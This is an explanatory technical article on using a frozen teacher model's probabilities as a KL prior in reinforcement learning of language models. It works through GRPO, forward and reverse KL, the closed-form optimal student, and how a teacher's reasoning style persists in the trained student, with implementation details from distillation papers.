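# Teacher models as priors in reinforcement learning of language models, and the risk of over-fitting to a teacher's reasoning style

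## What a teacher prior is and why it is added to a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Pretraining on a large body of text initially sets the probabilities, and developers then adjust them in post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on human preferences and, most recently, reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

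Teacher priors matter most in that last kind of training. The model in training, the student, writes answers and gets a reward for correct ones. A teacher prior is an extra term in the training objective that favours output to which a second model, the teacher, assigns high probability, or output that resembles the teacher's own. The teacher is usually frozen, so its parameters stay fixed while the student learns. Developers add the term because a reward for correctness provides very little information per answer, whereas a teacher can score every token. But the term rewards resemblance to the teacher, so it can favour a wrong answer that resembles the teacher's over a correct one that doesn't.

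### One mark for a whole response

Suppose a student model is given the problem "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. The student samples tokens until it stops, and the complete response is called a rollout. A verifier, here just an answer key, compares the final number with 408 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The company DeepSeek trained a well-known reasoning model this way. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes rule-based checks of the final answer for mathematics and test cases for code, with no constraint on the reasoning except a required format.

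A training algorithm has to turn such marks into changes of probability. *DeepSeek-R1* uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for one problem and compares them with each other. Rollout i, with mark r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's marks) / (standard deviation of the group's marks)

Suppose the student writes four rollouts. Their mean mark is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

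| Rollout | Text | Mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, no, 68, so 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −1.73 |

The update raises the probability of every token in rollouts 1 to 3 and lowers the probability of every token in rollout 4. The only mistake in rollout 4 is the 58, but the correct step "17 × 20 = 340" gets the same advantage of −1.73. In rollout 3, the same mistake gets +0.58 because the student corrected it in time. These misattributions average out over enough rollouts, since 58 leads to a wrong answer more often than 68 does, but this requires more samples. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a group has 16 rollouts, and a single rollout can be up to 32,768 tokens long in the earlier part of training, with all its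 tokens sharing one advantage.

This is why people call the feedback sparse. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, add that the mark gives no direct signal about tokens the student could have written at a given point but didn't. The student also learns nothing from a group whose four rollouts are all right or all wrong, because the standard deviation of their marks is zero.

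### What a teacher's probabilities add

Now let a teacher read the student's rollouts. It doesn't need to write anything. It only computes, at each position, how likely it finds the token the student chose. Look at the position just after "17 × 4 =", and pretend that each number is a single token and that only two candidates matter:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
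| 68 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.59 |
| 58 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |

The log-ratio is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's for a token the student sampled (natural logarithms throughout). Used as a reward, it penalizes the slip by 1.61 in both rollouts 3 and 4, and does not penalize "17 × 20 = 340" if the two models assign its tokens the same probabilities.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a real example using a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. A much larger teacher, which solves the problem correctly, gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the phrases leading to the student's mistake. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. In the multiplication problem,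 398 would also go unpenalised, because a competent teacher would give it a high probability after "340 + 58 =".

Thinking Machines explains the gain by the amount of information in the training signal. Reinforcement learning from a single score provides O(1) bits per rollout, regardless of length, while distillation from a teacher provides O(N) bits for a rollout of N tokens. The teacher's bits describe its preferences, and how many of them concern correctness depends on the teacher. Shi and colleagues observe that nothing ties this dense signal to verified outcomes.

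### Measuring the distance between student and teacher

To write a teacher into an objective, one needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over possible next tokens y,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Reverse KL puts the student first. For the two tokens above, it is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, which is the negative of the average log-ratio over the student's own samples. Forward KL puts the teacher first, which gives 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

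The two directions can favour quite different students, even though the gap between 0.51 and 0.37 is small. Suppose the teacher is evenly split at the start of the solution between "17 × 20" (as in rollout 1) and "17 × 25" (as in rollout 2), and the student opens with "17 × 20" 99% of the time. Reverse KL is 0.64, and it rises only to 0.69 if the student abandons "17 × 25" altogether. Forward KL is already 1.61 at 99%, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for "17 × 25" goes to zero. Song and Zheng (2026) write in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that reverse KL penalises student probability "on actions the teacher considers unlikely", while forward KL gives weight to the alternatives that the teacher supports.

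This is why reverse KL is often called mode-seeking (it settles on one of the teacher's habits) and forward KL mode-covering. These labels are most accurate when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly and has to trade one kind of mismatch for another. They are less reliable once a reward is added to the objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites work finding that, in language-model training, coverage depends mainly on the strength of the regularisation and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

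### Regulariser and prior

A regulariser is a term that holds a model back from extreme solutions which the main objective alone would allow. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why reinforcement learning of language models wants one. If the objective is reward and nothing else, and one response has the highest reward, then the optimal policy is to give that response every time. This happens even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. So practitioners commonly maximise

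average reward − β · KL(student ‖ reference policy)

where the reference policy is a fixed model, usually the student as it was before training, and β sets how much reward a given amount of drift has to earn. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a KL penalty of this kind with a coefficient of only 0.001, and replaces the reference with the latest student every 400 steps, so the leash there is long.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the distribution one holds before seeing evidence. Here the reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the best possible student is the prior reweighted by the reward. The word "prior" in "teacher prior" comes from this interpretation, with the teacher replacing the reference policy.

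Thinking Machines describe replacing the reference model with a teacher as a one-line change to a training script that already has a KL penalty. When the reference is the student's earlier self, the penalty slows the student's changes, but a stronger model as the reference pulls the student towards new behaviour. Using the teacher this way assumes, before any rollout has been scored, that good answers look like the teacher's.

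### Whose text, and which teacher

Training on a teacher's output predates these methods. In its simplest form, developers collect solutions the teacher has written and fine-tune the student to predict them token by token. But if the teacher always writes 17 × 4 = 68, its text contains no example of how to continue after 58, so a student that writes 58 by mistake has no example to follow. Such errors can compound. Song and Zheng cite a classic worst-case result in which an imitation error of ε per step on the expert's own states can lead to an accumulated loss that grows in proportion to ε times the square of the number of steps.

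In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollouts and the teacher scores them. Training reduces the student's reverse KL to the teacher on those rollouts. The pure form of the method uses no verifier. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after a wrong prefix. For example, a teacher given "17 × 4 = 58" may continue to 398, because that is the fluent continuation.

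The teacher need not be a bigger model either. In on-policy self-distillation, as *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes it, the same model is both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher, called a privileged teacher, also sees extra information, typically a verified solution. If that solution contains 17 × 4 = 68, even a model that is unreliable on that product will give 58 a low probability, and the student can learn from the difference. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) formulates the objective this way, with student and teacher sharing parameters and the reverse KL between them as a training penalty.

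An external teacher, by contrast, sees the same prompt as the student and is useful only for what it has already learned. The extra material given to a privileged teacher can vary. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) compared full correct solutions, summaries of them, and a correct solution paired with a wrong one.

### Over-optimisation

Concern about relying on a learned score predates teacher priors. The best-known measurements of the problem come from work on reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement (the "gold" score), trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score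 first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept improving, a pattern called over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given d; it had much the same effect as stopping early, though this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also ties the limit to data, with the achievable gain growing roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. A teacher's probabilities are also a proxy, so a student's answers can score better under the teacher while getting worse in quality.

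### Correctness and manner

Here are two solutions to the problem.

> 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408.

> Okay, let me see. 24 is close to 25, and 17 × 25 = 425. That's one 17 too many, so 425 − 17 = 408. Wait, let me check: 17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408. Good.
>
> **Answer: 408**

A verifier gives both a score of 1. They differ in reasoning style, meaning the features of a reasoning trace that can change without affecting its correctness. These features are length, discourse markers such as "okay" and "wait", layout, habits of backtracking and checking, and the choice among valid methods.

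The line between style and substance is not sharp, because a feature that looks like style can still contribute to performance. Checking is pure style in the solution above because there were no errors to catch, but a similar habit saved the answer in rollout 3. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example on a larger scale. The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward for staying in one. The text became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

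A teacher's probabilities reflect all of this at once. Suppose that, before stating the result, the student writes "So" with probability 0.9, while the teacher nearly always writes "Therefore" and gives "So" a probability of 0.05. The log-ratio for "So" is −2.89, compared with −1.61 for the multiplication error, so training on these values pushes the student harder to change its connective than to fix its arithmetic.

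Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, measured how common this is. A 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote 8,192 responses to 1,024 mathematics questions, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored every token. Fixed rules sorted the tokens into stylistic ones (discourse wording, answer labels, formatting) and mathematical ones (numbers, operators, variables, technical terms). The average size of the log-ratio was 1.226 on stylistic tokens and 0.347 on mathematical ones, so this teacher's feedback per token was about 3.5 times as strong on wording and layout. But mathematical tokens were almost eight times as numerous, so they still account for roughly twice as much of the total disagreement. The rules also classify tokens by their text, so they will count as stylistic some words that open a new line of reasoning.

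No threshold on the log-ratio fixes this, because a large disagreement may be about style or reasoning. Armandpour and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probability alone cannot distinguish a stylistic preference, such as between "therefore" and "so" or "four" and "4", from a correction of the reasoning. Telling them apart requires checking how each token affects the answer. Replacing 58 with 68 changes the answer from 398 to 408, while replacing "So" with "Therefore" leaves it at 408.

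## What the optimal student keeps from its teacher

An exact formula describes the student that best balances a reward for correct answers against a penalty for straying from the teacher. The reward determines how often this student is right, and the teacher determines which correct answers it gives most often.

### The formula and its proof

For a single problem, let π(y) be the probability that the student writes the complete response y, π_T(y) the teacher's probability for the same response, and R(y) its reward. The student should maximise

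J(π) = average of R(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_T)

where β is the teacher coefficient. The KL divergence here compares complete responses. It equals the sum of the token-by-token reverse KLs along a rollout, averaged over the student's rollouts. The best student is

π*(y) = π_T(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_T(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_T(y)) + β log Z. Put that in place of R(y) in the objective, and the teacher's probabilities cancel:

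J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the student, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

*Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) gives this proof for a model that passes each token through the same layers several times and takes its teacher from those passes. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which studies a small model that answers questions in several languages from English documents, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and calls it a standard result. The formula is the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues with the teacher as the prior.

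With a right/wrong reward, every correct response gets the same factor e^(1/β) and every wrong one gets a factor of 1. If the teacher is right with probability p, the optimal student is right with probability

q* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The reward multiplies the teacher's odds of being right by e^(1/β), so q*/(1 − q*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p). When β is large, that factor is close to 1 and the student copies the teacher, including its mistakes. As β approaches zero, q* approaches 1, as long as p is above zero. Zhang's Proposition 1 matters for style because it shows that the student keeps exactly the teacher's relative probabilities among correct responses, and also among wrong ones.

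### A nine-to-one preference

The earlier example gave two correct solutions to 17 × 24, a chatty one that checks itself (style A) and a single line of arithmetic (style B). Suppose the teacher writes a correct answer in style A with probability 0.27, a correct answer in style B with probability 0.03, and a wrong answer with probability 0.70. At β = 0.5 the factor for correct answers is e² = 7.39, so the weights are 1.995, 0.222 and 0.70. Dividing by their sum gives the third row of the table.

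| β | Correct, style A | Correct, style B | Wrong | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the teacher itself) | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.054 | 0.462 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.076 | 0.240 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.863 | 0.096 | 0.041 | 9 to 1 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 9 to 1 |

At β = 0.5, accuracy has risen from 30% to 76%, but the student still writes nine correct answers in style A for each one in style B. No positive β changes this ratio, because the same factor multiplies the probabilities of correct answers in both styles.

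A developer who wants an even split must add a reward of β · log 9 for style B. At β = 0.5 this bonus is 1.10, more than the whole reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.01 it is only 0.022, but the split is then very sensitive to the size of the bonus, and a bonus of 0.05 would put style B ahead by about sixteen to one. The same arithmetic applies to any accidental difference in reward between two styles.

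The same coefficient β also produces different accuracies with different teachers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) solves the formula for the β that produces a chosen accuracy. The paper uses the student's base model as the anchor, but the algebra is the same for a teacher. For 90% accuracy, β should be 0.23 if the anchor is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. For the teacher in the example, β should be 0.33. If the anchor is already right 90% of the time, no reward is necessary. A β copied from someone else's run therefore sets an unknown target accuracy unless the two teachers are about equally accurate on the problems.

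The penalty limits how far accuracy can rise as well as how far style can drift. *Distill Where the Student Goes* applies a standard inequality under which, for rewards between 0 and 1, the student's average reward can differ from the teacher's by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two models. In the example at β = 0.5, the divergence is 0.45, which allows a gain of at most 47 percentage points, and the optimal student gains 46.

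### Lowering β to zero

The last row of the table is the teacher with its wrong answers removed. Dymetman calls the equivalent distribution for a base model the "filtered model" and proves that, of all distributions that are always right, it is the closest to the anchor. Weakening the teacher term therefore does not make the student neutral between styles.

When β is exactly zero, there is no penalty, so every distribution that is always right earns the same average reward, whether it splits nine to one, splits evenly, or uses only style B. The student's final distribution then depends on where it starts and how training changes it.

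Suppose a developer trains to the optimum at β = 0.5 and then switches the teacher off. Both styles earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the student back towards an even split. In the simplest model, each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable score and the gradient is exact. The scores of correct answers rise in proportion to how often the student writes them, so the ratio of style A to the other style grows from nine to one to about 45 to one by the time accuracy reaches 99%. A real network shares parameters between responses and won't follow this path exactly, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to the reward objective itself, with a KL penalty only opposing that pressure.

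At very small positive values of β, the student may also be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman shows this with a toy student that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences are correct, but the student conditions each token only on the previous one. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three correct sequences, although the filtered distribution gives about half its probability to the other six. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. A more flexible student, which could represent the target exactly, also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from a solution at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which is a reason to lower β in stages.

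### Responses the teacher rules out

A response with zero probability under the teacher has zero probability under the optimal student, however high its reward. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 10⁻¹² to a third correct style, such as that of a brilliant but unusual proof. Even as β approaches zero, the optimal student writes in this style only about three times in a trillion attempts, because styles A and B earn the same reward and the teacher gives them much higher probability.

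The formula's prediction seems more favorable when all the correct responses are rare. If the teacher is right once in a million attempts, any β below about 0.07 makes the optimal student right more often than wrong. But the verifier can only reward a correct rollout after the student generates it, and a student that resembles this teacher may never generate one during training.

### Adding the reference policy

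Many training runs hold the student close to a reference policy as well as to the teacher. Give the teacher's penalty a share w of the total coefficient β, and the reference policy's the remaining 1 − w. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the optimum is then

π*(y) ∝ π_T(y)^w · π_ref(y)^(1−w) · exp(R(y)/β)

which puts a weighted geometric mean of the two anchors where the teacher used to be. If a run sets two separate coefficients, β is their sum and w is the teacher's fraction of it.

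Suppose each style is a single response and the reference policy is neutral, with probability 0.15 for each correct style and 0.70 for wrong answers. With equal weights on the teacher and the reference policy, the ratio of A to B becomes √(9 × 1), or three to one. At a total β of 0.5, the student answers correctly in style A 55% of the time and in style B 18% of the time, for an accuracy of 74%. The second anchor weakens the style preference and lowers accuracy only slightly. If the reference policy had favoured style B by nine to one, the two preferences would have cancelled out.

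*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the same geometric mean for distillation from several teachers, without a task reward. As a modelling simplification, it treats the initial student as one more teacher. A geometric mean gives each teacher something close to a veto. In one of the paper's examples, an expert with 90% of the weight gives the correct response a probability of 0.99, and a misleading teacher has the other 10%. As the misleading teacher's probability for the correct response falls towards zero, so does the student's. Forward KL would give an ordinary weighted average, which could never fall below 0.89.

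In the example with ten possible responses, the misleading teacher's probability would have to fall to about 10⁻¹⁸ to bring the student down to 50%. That is the probability of a whole response, and over 1,000 tokens a log-probability disadvantage of only 0.04 per token is enough to reach it. Mild preferences about wording can add up in the same way, so a nine-to-one ratio between two particular long responses is modest.

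The probabilities of individual tokens can be even less intuitive. Di and colleagues combine an expert that picks the right first token 99% of the time with a teacher that has 10% of the weight and always chooses between two tokens with equal probability. The expert's continuations are predictable after the right first token and random after the wrong one. Under their formula, the right first token has a probability of 98% when responses are one token long, about 85% at 40 tokens, and less than 50% beyond about 67 tokens. The probability falls because the geometric mean boosts unlikely responses, and far more of these begin with the wrong token.

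A privileged teacher acts as a different anchor for each solution it might see. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that such a teacher can widen the model's original ratio between two correct answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would keep it. For example, suppose the model prefers style A by nine to one, 90% of the solutions shown to the teacher are in style A, and each solution doubles the teacher's odds for its own style. The geometric mean of the teacher's odds over solutions then favours A by 9 × 2^0.8, or about sixteen to one. In the paper's small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, self-distillation ended up with only one group at every KL strength tried, while GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept both. This is partly because the teacher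 changes with the student and sees the student's own correct answers, which creates a feedback loop.

### The teacher term as a reward

The teacher penalty can also be written as a reward. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of any reference policy gives the identity

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = average of log(π_T(y)/π_ref(y)) under π − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The averaged quantity is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a response is under the teacher than under the reference policy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use the identity to show that on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning on the implicit reward, with a KL penalty of equal weight. The choice of reference policy doesn't matter here because it cancels out. Shi and colleagues write the identity for single tokens and sum the token rewards over a response, which gives exactly the implicit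 reward of the whole response. They can then compare this reward with the verifier's score and use the comparison to weight the teacher.

With a task reward R included, the student maximises R + β · (implicit reward) while staying close to the reference policy. With the neutral reference policy from above, the implicit reward is log(0.27/0.15) = 0.59 for correct answers in style A, log(0.03/0.15) = −1.61 for correct answers in style B, and zero for wrong answers. At β = 0.5, the total reward is therefore 1.29 for a correct answer in style A, 0.20 for a correct answer in style B, and zero for a wrong answer. If β is above about 0.62, a correct answer in style B receives less total reward than a wrong answer.

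Yang and colleagues also multiply the implicit reward by a factor λ. Without a task reward, the optimum is then π_T^λ · π_ref^(1−λ), normalised. Values between 0 and 1 reproduce the geometric mean, and values above 1 push the student past the teacher. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model, using teachers they made by training the same model further with reinforcement learning. At λ = 1, the student closely matched its teacher in accuracy and response length. At 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, both measures fell between those of the original model and the teacher, and rose steadily with λ. So the formula predicts the general direction well in this favourable case, where student and teacher have the same size and origin.

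### Where training departs from the formula

The formula describes the student at the optimum, but real runs stop long before reaching it. Zhang used β = 0.01, for which the factor e^(1/β) is about 10⁴³. At the optimum, the student would hardly ever fail on a training problem that its teacher had any realistic chance of solving. In practice, 100 training steps raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.15% to 64.20%, while training with the reward alone raised it to 62.32%. These benchmarks differ from the training problems, but the reward-only run still got only 68% of its rollouts on the training problems right at the end.

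The starting student therefore matters even without an explicit reference policy. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) derives that token-level reverse KL pushes on each token in proportion to the student's probability of reaching that point in the text, multiplied by its probability of choosing that token there. Other things equal, a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a push 500 times weaker than one with a probability of 0.5. A student that starts by writing almost entirely in style B may finish well short of the teacher's nine-to-one ratio.

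GRPO also changes the effective coefficient, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's marks has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on problems that the student almost always or almost never solves. Two correct answers in the same group still get the same advantage, so the division alone does not favour either style.

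Implementations also often average the penalty over the tokens of a response, but the formula requires a sum. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses the average and notes that its closed form is then only a simplified picture. If every response had 1,000 tokens, averaging would divide β by 1,000. When lengths vary, longer responses get a weaker penalty per token, so no single β applies to the whole run. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) makes the same point about length-weighted losses in distillation.

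Most updates account only for the next token, which is the departure with the most complicated effect on style. The exact gradient of the response-level KL credits each token with its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, since an early choice affects the tokens that follow. Yang and colleagues report that current practice keeps only the token's own log-ratio. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes out the omitted part and describes the shortened update as a biased substitute with lower variance.

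The effect on a style preference depends on where the preference appears in the response. Suppose the first token determines the style, and treat the rest of the solution as a single choice. If the teacher opens in style A 90% of the time and is right 30% of the time after either opening, next-token training keeps the ratio of style A to the other style at nine to one among correct answers, for every β. The whole preference is in the log-ratio of the opening token.

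Now suppose the teacher opens evenly, but is right 54% of the time after an A opening and 6% of the time after a B opening. The overall probabilities are still 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70, so the exact optimum is still nine to one. But the next-token update does not lower the probability of a B opening to account for the unlikely tokens that come later in a correct style B solution. If training runs until these updates balance, the ratio is 8.9 to one at β = 0.5, 2.9 to one at β = 0.25 and almost even at β = 0.1. Next-token training can therefore weaken a preference for the method that the teacher completes correctly more often. Preferences about wording and layout last better, because the teacher's probabilities differ at the token where the student makes the choice.

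## Setting up training with a teacher's probabilities

Training with a teacher prior follows the ordinary GRPO loop, plus a pass in which the teacher reads what the student has written:

```
repeat:
    problems = next batch
    rollouts = student writes G responses to each problem
    marks    = verifier checks each response
    A        = (marks - group mean) / group standard deviation
    lp_S     = student log-probability of every token in the rollouts
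    lp_T     = teacher log-probability of the same tokens
    weight   = A + beta * (lp_T - lp_S)        # treated as a constant
    loss     = -average over tokens of (weight * lp_S)
    update the student to lower the loss
```

This is a simple form of GRPO when beta is zero, and on-policy distillation when A is removed. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining the two, and later methods use KDRL as a baseline.

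### Sampling from the student

On-policy distillation can work with one rollout per problem, because the teacher scores each rollout separately. GRPO needs a group of rollouts for each problem, so using it to add a verifier's reward means a batch of the same size covers fewer problems. A batch of 128 rollouts covers 128 problems with one rollout each, but only 16 with eight each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested this trade-off without a verifier. For a fixed batch size, one rollout per problem gave higher final accuracy than two or eight.

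A student can still learn from repeated problems. Thinking Machines trained a student on a single calculus problem for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each, and the student roughly matched its teacher on a separate competition benchmark. Using a teacher also saves sampling time because it can score an unfinished rollout, whereas a verifier needs the final answer.

### Scoring the tokens

Scoring takes one forward pass of the teacher over existing text. The two models must share a vocabulary, which in practice usually means choosing them from the same family. In *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed the extra work for an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. A training batch took 491 seconds with GRPO alone and 568 seconds with the teacher added, about 16% more.

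Total compute can be higher if the teacher encourages longer answers. In 80 hours, Xu and colleagues could run about 460 steps of GRPO, 280 steps of the combined method or 200 steps of distillation alone.

The cheapest option is to score only the token that the student sampled. The log-ratio R (teacher minus student) can then enter the loss in different forms. Two common ones, known as k2 and k3, are

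k2 = R²/2  and  k3 = e^R − R − 1

Averaged over the student's samples, k3 gives the exact value of the reverse KL and k2 does not, but k2 has the correct gradient for training. Lowering k2 pushes a token's log-probability in proportion to R, as reverse KL requires, while lowering k3 pushes it in proportion to e^R − 1. In the earlier example, where the student was undecided between 68 and 58, k2 gives pushes of +0.59 and −1.61, while k3 gives +0.80 and −0.80.

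The k3 update, (e^R − 1) · ∇log π, averaged over the student's samples, equals the sum of π_T · ∇log π over the vocabulary, which is the direction that lowers *forward* KL. A developer who picks k3 because it estimates reverse KL well therefore trains on forward KL at each position. The factor e^R − 1 also never falls below −1, however low the teacher's probability for a token. Xu and colleagues found that k2 scored 1.4 percentage points higher than k3 on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition often used as a benchmark. Responses also grew longer more quickly with k2.

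The alternative is to compare the two models over the whole vocabulary at each position. This gives a less noisy estimate because it covers both 68 and 58 in one calculation, without waiting for the student to sample each of them. But it takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one 20,000-token response needs three billion teacher probabilities, or 6 gigabytes at two bytes each.

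A common compromise is to keep only the teacher's most likely tokens. When Xu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of those tokens to add up to one, reward soon fell and long responses filled with repetition, probably because tokens outside the list received extreme penalties. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, kept the top 512 tokens and pooled the rest into one extra category. The pooled category has some probability under the teacher, so the penalty stays finite.

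### Combining the teacher with the verifier

The pseudocode adds the teacher term to the loss, separately from the reward. Another option is to subtract a penalty from each rollout's reward before computing advantages. When Xu and colleagues tried this, training collapsed early, whereas training with the teacher term in the loss improved steadily.

Suppose a response has 10,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.1. The log-ratios add up to −1,000, so even with β = 0.002 the penalty is 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. The ranking of rollouts then depends mostly on length and style. Group normalisation also discards the token-by-token detail that the teacher was added to provide.

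An added loss keeps the detail, but it can work against the verifier by penalising tokens in correct answers. Zhang and colleagues designed their method, RLAD, to avoid this. It changes a part of GRPO that the pseudocode leaves out. Implementations often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so they multiply each advantage by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the student sampled it. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing. RLAD replaces the denominator with a mixture of the old student and the teacher:

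ratio = π / (π_old^α · π_T^(1−α))

The main experiments use α = 0.5, and the logic puzzle experiments set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. For the token 58, the mixture is √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22, so the ratio starts at 2.24. In rollout 3, where the student made the slip and then corrected it, this ratio is already above the upper limit, so 58 gets no reinforcement. In rollout 4, which ended wrong, the ratio multiplies the penalty on 58 by 2.24. For 68, the ratio starts at 0.75, below the lower limit, so a wrong rollout that contains this correct step doesn't lower its probability. RLAD thus removes several of GRPO's misattributions, provided the teacher is right about the arithmetic.

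But the rule works the same way on style. For the student that writes "So" with probability 0.9 when its teacher gives that word 0.05, the ratio starts at 4.24. Correct rollouts no longer reinforce "So", and wrong rollouts penalise it more than four times as strongly, so on balance the student still learns to avoid it. Unlike an added loss, RLAD also gives no teacher signal on a problem that every rollout gets wrong, because all the advantages are zero.

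Zhang and colleagues report clear gains for RLAD over both baselines, KDRL and GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, an 8-billion-parameter base model trained with RLAD averaged 66.5 on five mathematics test sets, compared with 64.9 for KDRL and 61.0 for GRPO. They chose checkpoints by their score on the 2024 AIME, which is also one of the test sets, but the three methods rank the same when it is excluded. On logic puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter student rose from 44% accuracy to 76% with GRPO, 92% with KDRL and 94% with RLAD. Nearly all of RLAD's improvement over GRPO on these puzzles comes from having a teacher rather than from the trust region.

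The trust region matters more with a weak teacher. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model was the teacher for a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the same puzzles, KDRL scored 91.0%, below the 95.0% of GRPO with no teacher. RLAD scored 94.6%, so it avoided most of the drop but gained nothing from the weaker model.

### Setting the coefficient

The coefficients in these experiments are small. KDRL's default is β = 0.002. At that value, the teacher adds −0.003 to the weight of the slip in rollout 3, while the verifier adds +0.58. The weight would turn negative only if β were above 0.36.

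Such a small term can still matter because the verifier's contributions largely cancel. A token that appears in all four rollouts gets +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, which adds up to zero, while the teacher's contributions to that token can all have the same sign. When every rollout in a group earns the same mark, the teacher provides the only signal.

Xu and colleagues tried fixed coefficients of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. The largest made responses grow quickly until many hit the length limit, and the smallest made little use of the teacher. They then started at 0.005 and lowered the coefficient β by 0.00005 a step, reaching a floor of 0.001 at step 80 of 280. The argument for lowering it is that guidance helps most while the student rarely succeeds alone. The measured benefit was slight, with an average of 57.2 on six mathematics benchmarks compared with 56.8 for a fixed 0.002.

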